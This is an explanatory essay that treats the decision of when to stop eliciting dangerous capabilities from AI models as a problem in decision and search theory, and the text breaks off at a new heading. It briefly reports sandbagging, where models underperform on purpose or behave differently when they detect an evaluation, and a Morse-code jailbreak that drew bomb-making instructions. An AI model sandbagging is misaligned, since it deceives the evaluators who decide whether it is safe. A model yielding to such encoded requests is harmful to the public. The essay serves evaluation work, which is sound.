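# Weighing the cost of capability elicitation against the loss from missing a dangerous capability

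## What elicitation is, and the two errors that stopping can cause

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause serious harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and so do some government institutes. The result determines whether the model can be released as it is or must be given safeguards or withheld. Testers can always try something else, so if they haven't found the capability, they must eventually stop and declare it absent. If they stop too early, a dangerous model may be released as harmless, but further testing costs money and delays the release. Choosing when to stop is a problem in decision theory, and the answer depends on how likely the capability was in the first place, how good more testing would be at exposing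 it, what that testing costs, and how much damage a mistake would do.

When a model completes a dangerous task in testing, it has the capability. A failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, because the testers may have used the wrong method. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error). A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, which is software that provides tools and a procedure for working through a task. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt, and all of them when it had several attempts. The 5% therefore reflected the first set-up as well as the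 model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, describes a capability claim that leaves out how the testers drew out the performance as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

Elicitation is the effort to make a model show the most it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage planning, access to tools such as a command line, generating many answers and keeping the best, scaffolds, and set-ups in which several copies of the model criticise one another. Testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the task. Hidden headroom is the difference between what a model has shown in testing and what someone with specified resources could make it do. On that benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo had 95 percentage points of hidden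 headroom for anyone able to build the Naptime scaffold and run it several times.

A capable model might fail because the elicitation technique is weak, but it might also fail by chance. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model produces a harmful output once in a thousand tries, a benchmark of 520 independent prompts would still find none 59% of the time. Other failures originate in the model's training. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* names three: sandbagging, where a model strategically underperforms to look safer than it is; an aversion to harmful tasks that persists even after training meant to remove it; and imitation of human methods on tasks where the model has better methods of its own. Testers may also never think of the input that matters. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025)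 cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. The paper concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

### Absent for whom?

No test could support the claim "this model cannot do X" taken literally, because it covers every prompt, tool and training run that anyone might devise. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so elicitation has no natural stopping point.

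A claim that a capability is absent has to mean that it is absent for an actor with a stated budget, level of skill, and access to the model. The DeepMind document takes as its standard the amount of enhancement that "a motivated bad actor" would carry out. The EU's code of practice for AI similarly requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Companies tend to leave the actor vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy under which testers should extrapolate their effort to the resources of the actors in the company's threat models. The reviewers gave this 75% and criticized the company for not saying what it assumed those resources to be.

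Redwood Research distinguishes two uses of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on the dangerous behaviour that something in a model's ordinary deployment inputs might unlock, whether or not anyone intended it.

For human adversaries, the check is to compare their labour and skill with those of the red team (testers who play the attacker). A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone-wolf terrorists it stands in for, and its members are probably more skilled. The red team can also read about any better scaffold that outsiders publish. But if the adversary is the whole community of open-source developers, no red team can match it. Redwood's argument also depends on the model and its surroundings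 staying fixed, so a developer has to repeat the tests as methods improve, and has to keep the model on secure servers to be able to respond to new results.

Generalization-bounding elicitation has no such headcount. The developer has to build a stand-in for the model itself that behaves at least as dangerously as the real model might if it were sandbagging, and then argue that the stand-in is pessimistic enough. Most of Redwood's analysis concerns how that argument can go wrong.

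Redwood disagrees with Barnett and Thiergart less than their definitions suggest. Redwood defines elicitation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on performance, while Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations can establish only lower bounds, since nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached a model's best performance. But Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse, provided that they are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities and that nobody steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which would put the thief on equal terms with the evaluators. They think present-day evaluators almost certainly fall short of this. They see no remedy for a misaligned system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had managed to elicit. Redwood calls the effectiveness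 of elicitation "a messy empirical question". For human adversaries, then, the dispute is about how often a given team would find a capability that exists, which is a quantity one can model.

### Two actions, two errors

When testing stops, the developer either clears the model, releasing it as lacking the capability, or restricts it, applying safeguards or withholding it as if the capability were present. A developer can restrict a model without proof that it has the capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development. It expanded its testing and, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. It concluded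 that the model met the threshold only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it released Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. This release still counts as restricting, because OpenAI was treating the capability as present.

Anthropic (2026) describes being in the same position for longer. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either. Slower laboratory studies have not settled the question, partly because stronger models are available by the time the studies finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards despite this uncertainty.

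A model either has the dangerous capability or lacks it, and the developer either clears the model or restricts it, so there are four possible outcomes. L is the loss if the developer clears a model that has the capability, and B is the cost of restricting a model.

| | Capability present | Capability absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | L = $1 billion (a miss) | 0 |
| **Restrict** | B = $50 million | B = $50 million (needless) |

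A miss is declaring a dangerous capability absent when the model has it and the stated actor can reach it. The opposite error is restricting a model that never had the capability. This error attracts less attention, but safeguards take computing power and engineers' time and turn away legitimate users, and a delayed release earns nothing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published while Astra's status was still unresolved and shortly after a separate security incident, gives some idea of the burden. The company estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what it was monitoring, and many Astra workloads were still on hold.

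The table makes two simplifying assumptions that matter. The first is that B is the same in both columns, because the developer pays for the safeguards whether or not they are needed. The second is that restricting works completely. If the safeguards only partly work, some of L also belongs in the bottom left cell, and restricting is less attractive than it looks in the table.

All the figures in this example are invented. Let p, the probability that the capability is present, be 10% before any further testing. A month of elicitation costs c = $100,000. The detection rate a, which measures how quickly elicitation exposes the capability if it is present, is 1 per month.

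Clearing this model now has an expected loss of 10% of $1 billion, or $100 million, while restricting it costs $50 million for certain. So the developer should not clear it now. But restricting it now is not obviously right either, because there is a 90% chance that the $50 million would prevent no loss. The two actions have the same expected cost when pL = B, which is at a probability of B/L = 5%. This is the clearing threshold, p*. If more testing could bring the probability below 5%, clearing would become the cheaper action, and the information might well be worth more than the $100,000 a month that testing costs.

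### What a failed test does to the probability

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models like this one have the capability, and that testers work on each of the 1,000 for a month. A detection rate of 1 per month means that in any short stretch of work, say a hundredth of a month, the testers have about a 1% chance of exposing a capability that is still hidden. Over a whole month, the chance of missing a capability that is present is then e⁻¹, or about 37%. So the testers expose the capability in about 63 of the 100 models and miss it in 37. They also find nothing in the 900 models that lack it. That leaves 937 models with a clean result, of which 37, or 3.9%, are dangerous.

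This is Bayes' rule. For effort t that has found nothing, the general form is

p(t) = p·e^(−at) / (p·e^(−at) + 1 − p).

A second failed month lowers the probability to 1.5%, and after six it is about 0.03%. It never reaches zero, because e^(−at) is positive for every t. Barnett and Thiergart are therefore right that failure to elicit a capability cannot prove that the capability is absent. But failure can still be strong evidence of absence, because in the example a single failed month moves the probability across the clearing threshold.

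The strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on a, the detection rate. With a rate of 0.1 per month instead of 1, the same failed month would move the probability from 10% to only 9.1%. Evaluators seldom know their detection rate. Kaur proposes measuring it with a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability and recording how often it succeeds. Developers routinely build such reference models, Kaur writes, but almost none of them report the resulting rate, and without it nobody can weigh a null result. Even a measured rate will be too high if the model under test behaves differently when it detects an evaluation and the reference model does not.

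The formula also assumes that each month's work has an independent chance of success. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from one expert, each building on the last, as a single trial, because an independent repetition means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Six months spent on variations of one bad idea will therefore not bring the probability down to 0.03%.

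### Where the theory comes from

Few people who write about AI evaluations frame the decision of when to stop testing in terms of losses. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It describes the trade-off between more testing and undiscovered failures, and gives an algorithm that lets a developer stop once the probability of meeting a new kind of failure is below a chosen tolerance, with a guarantee that holds however often the developer checks. But the developer has to supply the tolerance, and the rule does not take severity into account, so it treats an unseen failure that would delete a file the same as one that would cause an epidemic.

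The software in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) ends testing when its estimate of a model's success rate is precise enough. The only exception is for estimated success rates below 1%, where the software by default multiplies the width of the uncertainty interval by five before comparing it with the target, so that testing continues longer where a rare success would matter most. The factor of five is a rough substitute for an estimate of the loss from missing a dangerous capability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how likely a set of tests is to detect a given level of danger, and deliberately leaves out the harm that the danger might do.

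Under Kaur's rule, the developer deploys if the odds that the model is unsafe, after testing, are no higher than the cost of a needless delay divided by the cost of deploying an unsafe model. In the running example, a miss costs $950 million more than restricting would have, and a needless restriction wastes $50 million, so the odds must be no higher than 1 to 19, the same 5% threshold as before. The odds start at 1 to 9, so a clean result has to multiply them by 9/19 (about 0.47) or less. One month of failed elicitation multiplies them by 0.37, which is enough. The rule sets how much evidence the developer needs before clearing the model, but it treats c, the price of testing, only as a limit on the number of trials, so it cannot be used to decide whether the evidence is worth buying.

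For that, one has to look to older fields. Industrial statisticians have long treated approval as a decision that can go wrong in two ways. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) compares the loss from accepting a bad manufacturing process with the loss from rejecting a good one, weights each by its probability given the data, and picks the action with the lower expected loss. Search theory deals with how long to keep looking for an object that may not be there. Safety law addresses how far spending on a precaution may exceed the harm it is expected to prevent.

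## Expected loss and the value of one more test

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, gave business managers a method for deciding whether evidence is worth buying. The manager first works out what to do without more evidence. Then they work out what they would do after each result a test might give, and compare the average outcome with the outcome of deciding now. On this view, a test has value only if some result would change the decision.

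A developer who decides now minimizes expected loss by clearing the model when p is below the clearing threshold p* = B/L, where pL equals B, and restricting it when p is above. The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to L, so a developer with $1 million safeguards and a possible loss of $20 million has the same 5% threshold as the developer in the running example.

If the safeguards prevent only 80% of the loss, the expected loss from restricting is B plus 0.2pL, and the threshold rises to B/(0.8L), or 6.25%. A developer with weaker safeguards should therefore clear a model slightly more readily, because restricting it prevents less of the loss. The calculations below again assume that safeguards work completely.

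### What certainty would be worth

Before pricing a real test, it helps to price a perfect one. Suppose the developer could learn for certain whether the model has the capability. There is a 10% chance that the answer is yes, in which case the developer restricts the model and pays $50 million. Otherwise the developer clears it and loses nothing. The expected loss is $5 million. Without the answer, the best available action is to restrict, at $50 million. The difference, $45 million, is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI:

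EVPI = min(pL, B) − pB.

Ronald Howard, an engineer, explained the same quantity in 1966 by imagining a clairvoyant. A company bidding for a contract doesn't know the lowest rival bid, and Howard calculated the most it should pay the clairvoyant to reveal it.

Raiffa and Schlaifer derive the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) from opportunity loss, the gap between what a decision-maker gets and what they would have got by choosing with full knowledge. Restricting a safe model wastes $50 million, and there is a 90% chance that the model is safe, so the expected opportunity loss of restricting is $45 million. Clearing a dangerous model costs $950 million more than restricting it, and there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, so the expected opportunity loss of clearing is $95 million. A sensible developer who had to act now would choose the smaller expected loss and restrict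 the model, so EVPI is $45 million.

The $45 million doesn't depend on L. As long as p is above the clearing threshold, EVPI is (1 − p)B, whether the loss is $10 billion or $100 billion. A developer above the threshold will restrict the model anyway, which prevents the catastrophe, so information can only save the cost of unnecessary safeguards. Below the threshold, the developer will clear the model, so information can prevent a miss, and EVPI is p(L − B), which grows with L. At p = 1% it is $9.5 million. EVPI peaks at the threshold, at $47.5 million, where clearing and restricting the model have the same expected loss.

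EVPI also caps the testing budget, because no programme of tests can be worth more than certainty. At $100,000 a month, the developer could rule out any plan longer than 450 months without knowing how good the tests are. This cap is very loose, but Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend starting with it because it takes one line to calculate.

### What an imperfect test is worth

Suppose a test exposes the capability in 80% of the models that have it and gives no false alarms. The table splits each action's expected loss by test result, with L at $1 billion.

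| | Test exposes the capability (8%) | Clean result (92%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | $80 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| **Restrict** | $4 million | $46 million | $50 million |

Without the test, a developer has to choose one row, and the better row has an expected loss of $50 million. The test lets the developer choose separately in each column, restricting after a detection ($4 million) and clearing after a clean result ($20 million), for a total of $24 million. The test therefore lowers the expected loss by $26 million, which is its expected value of sample information (EVSI). Subtracting the price of the test gives what Raiffa and Schlaifer call the expected net gain of sampling. The developer should choose the test, or series of tests, with the largest net gain.

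For a model that starts above the threshold, the general formula for a test with sensitivity s (the share of capable models that it exposes) is

EVSI = (1 − ps)B − p(1 − s)L,

or zero if that is negative. The first term is the restriction cost that the developer avoids after a clean result, and the second is the expected damage from the misses that get through. A month of elicitation at a detection rate of 1 has a sensitivity of 63%, so it is worth about $10.1 million and costs $100,000.

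Assuming no false alarms is reasonable when testers watch a model do the dangerous task itself. It is less reasonable for proxy tests, such as the quick biology tests that Anthropic's models pass, because passing them doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. If the 80% test also raised a false alarm for 10% of safe models, the developer would needlessly restrict those models and the EVSI would fall to $21.5 million.

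The benefit of a test and what is given up to run it must also be measured in the same unit before one can be subtracted from the other. Raiffa and Schlaifer don't require that unit to be money. In one of their examples, a clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug counts everything in patients cured, including the patients who do worse because they took part in the trial. But the director has to care about the thousandth patient as much as the first, and a developer who uses these formulas has to treat ten losses of $1 billion as being as bad as one loss of $10 billion.

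Suppose the loss is $10 billion. The clearing threshold falls to 0.5%, while EVPI is still $45 million. A clean result on the 80% test lowers p only from 10% to 2.2%, which is above the new threshold, so the developer restricts the model whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing. Its value had been falling by $20 million for every extra $1 billion of possible loss, and it reached zero at a loss of $2.3 billion.

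It would be easy to read this as saying that testing matters less when the stakes are higher. What it says is that weak testing does. To be worth anything above the threshold, a test has to be good enough for a clean result to reverse the decision to restrict, and this requires a sensitivity of at least

(p − p*) / (p(1 − p*)).

With a $1 billion loss the requirement is 52.6%. With a $10 billion loss it is about 95.5%.

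### Why free information cannot hurt

The 80% test was worthless at $10 billion, but it was not harmful. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that making a free observation before acting never lowers expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the problem Good was trying to solve to the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer imagined a gambler betting on a horse. One probability of a win is correct given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another is correct given that fact and many others. Ayer asked why the gambler should prefer to bet on the second if each is correct relative to its evidence. Good's answer is that the gambler can expect to do at least as well with the second, and possibly better.

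In the table above, a developer who sees the test result can pick the cheaper action in each column. A developer without the test must pick the same action in both columns, which the developer with the test can also do. So the sum of the smallest figures in the columns can never be greater than the smallest row total. The two are equal only when one action is best in every column, and then the test has no value because its result would not change the decision. This happens at $10 billion, where the entries for clearing are ten times as large, at $800 million and $200 million, and restricting is cheaper in both columns.

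Torsell lists several people who reached this result before Good. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in an unpublished two-page note, which Brian Skyrms found in the Ramsey archive at Cambridge in 1986. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a version about repeated bets in 1931. Leonard Savage gave an independent proof in 1954, and Good acknowledged the influence of Raiffa and Schlaifer's treatment of sampling. The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* summarize the theorem as a maxim for academics: "Never decide today what you might postpone until tomorrow", provided that you might learn something by waiting.

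Good's proof assumes that the observation is free, but delaying a release has a cost, so the net gain matters, not the EVSI alone. The proof also assumes that the developer has a single probability, updates it by Bayes' rule, and then chooses the action with the lower expected loss. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to people whose beliefs are imprecise.

### Tests that are worthless one at a time

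One natural stopping rule is to calculate the EVSI of each test before running it, and to stop when the test's price exceeds its EVSI. This rule is based only on the next test, and it can lead to serious mistakes.

Keep the loss at $10 billion and suppose the developer can buy two tests, each with 80% sensitivity, that miss the capability independently. Only 4% of capable models would pass both, so the pair has a sensitivity of 96%, just over the 95.5% requirement. Two clean results bring p down to 0.44%, below the threshold, and the developer clears the model. The pair is worth $5.2 million. But either test alone is worth nothing, so a developer who looks only one test ahead wouldn't pay even $100,000 for the first and would miss the value of the pair.

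More tests of the same kind make the mistake larger.

| Independent 80% tests | p after all are clean | Value of the whole series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44% | $5.2 million |
| 3 | 0.09% | $37.0 million |
| 4 | 0.02% | $43.4 million |
| 5 | 0.004% | $44.7 million |
| 6 | 0.0007% | $44.9 million |

If each test costs $100,000, the best plan is to run up to six tests and stop early if one exposes the capability. The plan's expected net gain is about $44 million, and following the one-step rule forfeits all of it.

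The size of a "step" is also arbitrary. Go back to the $1 billion loss and a detection rate of 1 per month. A month of elicitation is worth about $10 million. A week has a sensitivity of only 21%, well short of the 52.6% requirement, so a week is worth nothing. A developer who reviews the decision every Monday would therefore never begin, while one who reviews it monthly would go ahead, although the work on offer is identical. (Search theory avoids the problem by treating effort as continuous.)

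Looking only one step ahead is sometimes safe. *Sequential Decisions* describes the monotone case, in which once another observation isn't worth making, no later observation will be either. Its example is a test that either reveals the true answer with certainty or gives a result unrelated to it. An uninformative result leaves the probability unchanged, so if the test was worth running the first time, it is worth running again, and the best plan is to repeat it until it gives the answer. With an 80% chance of an answer each time, that takes 1.25 tests on average.

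Elicitation is different because only a detection is conclusive. At p = 10%, with $10 billion at stake, another test isn't worth buying. After one clean result, p falls to 2.2% and another test is worth $5.7 million. The value of another test rose after the point where testing would have ended under the one-step rule, so the case isn't monotone.

All this assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose 5% of capable models would pass every test of this type, perhaps because they sandbag whenever they recognise one. Then no number of repetitions can push the combined sensitivity above 95%. That is below the required 95.5%, so the series is again worth nothing. The developer would do better to look for a different kind of test.

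### Clear, keep testing, or restrict

Dynamic programming fully corrects short-sightedness by starting from the last decision and working backwards. Suppose the developer can buy at most two of the 80% tests, at $100,000 each, with $10 billion at stake.

After two clean results, p is 0.44%. Clearing the model then has an expected loss of $44.2 million and restricting it costs $50 million, so the developer would clear it. After only one clean result, the developer can restrict the model for $50 million or buy the second test. It would restrict the model if that test exposed the capability and clear it otherwise. The average cost, including the test, is $44.4 million, so the developer would buy the test. Before any testing, the developer can restrict the model for $50 million or buy the first test and take the option with the lower expected cost after each result, which costs $45.0 million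 on average. The developer should therefore begin testing, even though one clean result won't be enough to clear the model.

For a longer series, one solves the problem for at most three tests, then at most four, and so on. *Sequential Decisions* warns that the plan these solutions approach isn't always the best one when the number of tests is unlimited, so one has to check. Its example is a coin-flipping game in which the prize grows with each head in a row and a single tail wipes it out. Each extra flip slightly raises the expected prize, so no stopping point is best, but a player who never chooses to stop eventually flips a tail and ends up with nothing.

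If each test has a fixed price, the developer should clear at once when p is low, restrict without testing when p is high, and keep testing when p is in between. Abraham Wald found the same three-range solution in the 1940s for choosing between two statistical hypotheses when each observation costs money. The table gives the boundaries between the ranges for a $1 billion loss and an unlimited supply of independent 80% tests.

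| Price per test | Clear now | Keep testing | Restrict without testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | p below 0.013% | 0.013% to 99.7% | p above 99.7% |
| $5 million | p below 0.66% | 0.66% to 79% | p above 79% |
| $20 million | p below 2.6% | 2.6% to 13.9% | p above 13.9% |

The 5% clearing threshold falls inside the middle range in every row. It is the right dividing line for a developer who can't test any further, but one who can should usually keep testing after p drops below it. In the running example, a single clean 80% test brings p to 2.2%. That is still far above the level at which testing should stop if each test costs $100,000, but it is low enough to clear the model if each test costs $20 million.

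In the top row, even a developer who is 99% sure of danger should keep testing, because the tests are cheap and independent and a 1% chance of saving $50 million is worth $500,000. The middle range would shrink if the tests shared blind spots or if the delay cost much more than the testers' wages.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Most practical stopping rules for AI tests aim for a precise measurement instead. optstop, the software that Pilditch wrote at AISI, calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability (97% by default). It stops testing when the range is narrower than a width the user sets, which is 5 percentage points in the paper's experiments. The rule applies to repeated attempts at one task and to the average over a group of tasks.

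Some results are too noisy to give a narrow interval in a reasonable number of trials. optstop has a stabilisation rule for these cases. It fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops testing when the line is nearly flat and the widths show no sign of falling steeply again. By then, more trials add little precision.

For estimated success rates below 1%, the fivefold caution factor effectively reduces a 5-point target to 1 point and makes the stabilisation rule five times as strict.

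Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of scoring with three levels of performance. Each setting ran to its full length of about 2,000 trials while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and in the most extreme setting it needed only 54. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores differed from those of the full run by an average of 0.006. The main experiment did not test the fivefold caution factor, which never came into play because even the weakest performer, GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard mathematics problems, succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch examines the factor in a separate sensitivity analysis.

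None of optstop's settings represents the loss from missing a dangerous capability, so a developer who enters the same target width gets the same stopping point whether a miss would cost $1 million or $10 billion. In a simplified calculation where every success rate is equally likely at the start and the model fails every time, the 97% interval becomes narrower than 5 percentage points after 68 failures and narrower than 1 point after 348. But a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average has a 71% chance of failing 348 times in a row. Whether a success rate that low matters depends on whether an attacker could make a few thousand attempts and on what one success would let them do, and the interval's width doesn't account for either.

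Starting assumptions also have the most influence when every attempt has failed. Raiffa and Schlaifer compare three priors for an unknown success rate. One treats all rates as equally likely, and the other two put nearly all the probability close to 0% and 100%. If a sample contains plenty of both successes and failures, the three give almost the same estimate. After 100 failures and no successes, however, the estimates are about 1%, 0.01% and 0.0004%, so only the first is above a threshold of 0.5%. optstop's default prior for a group of tasks puts about 95% of the probability on success rates between 5% and 95%. For numerical stability, its statistical model also keeps the success rate on every task at or above 0.25%. These choices do little harm to an ordinary benchmark score, but they are awkward when the question is whether an AI model can ever do something.

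A precision rule can also require more trials after the decision is settled. The interval narrows most slowly when a model succeeds about half the time, so optstop runs the most trials there. But if the task is dangerous, a few clear successes already show that the model has the capability and that the developer should restrict it, whether the success rate is 48% or 52%.

Pilditch distinguishes rules that stop testing when an estimate is precise enough from rules that stop when there is enough evidence to choose between stated alternatives. The paper places optstop in the first group, as a tool for describing how well a model performs. Clearing or restricting a model is a choice between stated alternatives, so it needs a rule from the second group.

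A bigger difficulty is that optstop measures performance under one elicitation set-up. More trials reduce the uncertainty about how often the model succeeds with the current prompts and tools, but provide very little information about what it could do with better ones. For GPT-4 Turbo before the Naptime scaffold, a precision rule would have stopped testing at a narrow interval around 5%. That interval would have been correct for the existing set-up, but far too low as an upper bound on what the model could do with better elicitation.

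AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a general introduction to the software, reports an earlier AISI finding that tests with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate what AI agents can do, especially newer ones. It also notes that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). It argues for stopping early so that the computing power can go where uncertainty remains. For a developer worried about missing a dangerous capability, that will often mean trying a new scaffold or a round of fine-tuning. Whether either is worth doing depends on p, B, L and the chance that it exposes something the old set-up missed.

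## Elicitation as a search for something that may not be there

The 80% test had a fixed price and gave its result all at once. In elicitation, testers usually try one thing after another, and the capability could turn up on any day or never. The US Navy had a similar problem when hunting submarines across large areas of ocean in the Second World War, and its operations researchers developed a mathematical theory of search. One of them, Bernard Koopman, set out the theory in a confidential report, *Search and Screening*, and later in three papers, the last of which was *The Theory of Search* (1957).

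A searcher starts with a probability for each place where the object might be. A detection function gives the chance that a given amount of effort in a place will find the object if it is there. When a search fails, the searcher uses Bayes' rule to move probability away from the places that got the most effort.

The simplest detection function, 1 − e^(−at), is the one in the running example. Koopman (1956), in *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, treats a lookout's successive glimpses as essentially independent trials. If every glimpse has the same small chance of success, the chance that all of them fail shrinks exponentially with time. Kaur objects to counting a hundred connected prompts as a hundred trials because, in these terms, the expert has taken one long glimpse.

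In elicitation, the "places" are techniques. Suppose testers know that a capability exists. They think there is an 80% chance that a better scaffold would expose it and a 20% chance that only fine-tuning would, and either technique has a detection rate of 1 per month if it is the right one. The best plan is to work only on scaffolds for the first 1.4 months. If the testers have found nothing by then, the two techniques are equally likely to be the right one, and they should divide their time evenly between them.

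The testers would calculate a 60% chance of success in those 1.4 months. But their true chance is 75% if a scaffold works and zero if only fine-tuning does. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) calls such an estimate the subjective detection probability and shows that a plan which maximizes it at every moment can do worse than another plan at finding the object. No plan can maximize the true probability at every moment unless the searcher knows where the object is. Hong assumes that the detection function comes from physical laws or from repeated testing. Sonar operators have both, but people who elicit capabilities from AI models have no such laws and seldom do the repeated testing.

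### When to give up

Unlike Koopman's submarines, a dangerous capability may not exist. *ILA Stopping Rules for a Search with Uncertain Sensor Capability* (Tatsuno and Kisi, 1982) gives a stopping rule for a searcher who doesn't know whether the object is in the area. It builds on *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width* (Richardson and Belkin, 1972), which shows when to abandon a search for a valuable object if the sensor's quality is unknown.

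Over the next short interval, the chance of finding the object is the probability that it is present, p(t), times the detection rate, a(t), times the length of the interval. Multiplying by the value of finding it, V, gives the expected benefit of searching a little longer. The searcher should continue while

p(t) · a(t) · V > c.

| Term | In a search at sea | In elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| p(t) | Probability that the object is in the area, after failing to find it for time t | Probability that the model has the capability, after elicitation has failed for time t |
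| a(t) | Expected detection rate of the sensor, if the object is there | Expected detection rate of the testers' methods, if the capability is there |
| V | Value of recovering the object | L − B |
| c | Cost of ships and crews per day | Cost of elicitation per month |

Finding a dangerous capability is worth L − B because the developer then restricts a model it would otherwise have cleared. It avoids the loss L and pays B for the safeguards. In the running example, L − B is $950 million.

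The same condition follows from writing out the expected loss of a developer who plans to search for time t and then clear the model if nothing turns up:

p(1 − e^(−at))B + p·e^(−at)·L + c[(1 − p)t + p(1 − e^(−at))/a].

The first term is the cost of restricting models in which testers find the capability, and the second is the loss from missing it. The third is the cost of testing, which stops early if testers find the capability. Planning for slightly more time lowers the total exactly when p(t)·a·(L − B) is greater than c.

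With a detection rate of 1 per month and a cost of $100,000 a month, the developer should stop testing when p(t) reaches about 0.01%, after almost seven months without finding the capability. The plan's expected loss is $5.7 million, made up of $5.0 million from restricting models that turn out to be dangerous, about $0.6 million from testing, and about $0.1 million from misses. Restricting the model without testing would cost $50 million, so the plan saves $44.3 million of the $45 million that perfect information would save.

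The rule assumes that the developer will clear the model on stopping. Unlike a searcher at sea, who goes home after giving up, a developer who gives up at p = 10% restricts the model. Finding the capability would not have changed that decision, so V is zero, not $950 million. p(t) falls below the 5% clearing threshold only after about three weeks of failure. The developer therefore has to compare the complete plan with immediate restriction before starting, as above, and can use the rule to decide when to stop once p(t) is below the threshold.

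Below the threshold, it is safe to decide whether to stop by looking only a moment ahead. Tatsuno and Kisi prove that p(t)·a(t) never rises while the search keeps failing, so if V doesn't rise and c doesn't fall, a search that has stopped being worth its cost will not become worthwhile again. This is the monotone case, unlike the earlier series of separate tests at p = 10%.

A slower search should last longer and leave more risk behind. If the detection rate is 0.1 per month, the developer should stop at a probability of about 0.1%, ten times higher than before, and needs about 47 months to get there. Few developers would wait four years, and a realistic c would include the cost of the delay. (The search should also last longer when L is larger, though not in proportion.)

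### When the search itself may be poor

So far we have assumed that the developer knows the detection rate. Usually it doesn't, so when a search finds nothing, either the model lacks the capability or the search was too weak to find it.

Richardson and Belkin describe a sensor by its sweep width, roughly the width of the strip that it searches effectively as it moves along, and they let this width be unknown. According to Kishi and Tatsuno (1981), in *Adaptive Search and Stop with Uncertain Sensor Capability*, searchers learned to take this uncertainty into account in 1968, while looking for the wreck of the submarine *Scorpion*. (Kishi and Kisi are the same person, and the two papers spell the name differently.)

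Suppose the developer thinks its methods are equally likely to be good, with a detection rate of 1.9 per month, or poor, with a rate of 0.1. The average is still 1 per month. A developer that can't justify even these equal odds has a harder problem, but this simple case shows how much the uncertainty matters.

| | Detection rate known to be 1 | Detection rate either 1.9 or 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| p after 1 failed month | 3.9% | 5.5% |
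| p after 6 failed months | 0.03% | 3.0% |
| Expected detection rate after 6 failed months, if the capability is present | 1 | 0.1 |
| When to stop | 7 months | 40 months |

If they had to decide after one month of finding nothing, a developer who is sure of its methods would clear the model, and one who is unsure would restrict it. After six months, the unsure developer's probability that the model has the capability is about a hundred times the sure developer's. Good methods would almost certainly have exposed the capability by then, so if it is there, the methods are almost certainly poor, and six months of searching with poor methods is very weak evidence of absence.

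The developer has learned very little about its methods. After six months of failure, the probability that they are poor has risen only from 50% to 51.5%. This is because the model probably lacks the capability, in which case good and poor methods both find nothing. More of the same testing won't quickly show which kind the developer has.

The uncertainty also affects the order of the search. Richardson and Belkin's plan starts at the likeliest location and spreads outwards, and they claimed that the search should spread more slowly when the sensor's quality is uncertain. A later technical note, *On the Rate of Expansion of Gamma Search Plans*, showed that this is true only after the search has failed for some time. Earlier on, the search should spread faster, because the sensor may be good enough to have already ruled out the likeliest area. After a long failure, it is more likely that the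 sensor is poor, so the likeliest area is worth searching again. For elicitation, this suggests trying several techniques early and, if they all fail, persisting longer with the most promising ones.

### The beacons of Air France 447

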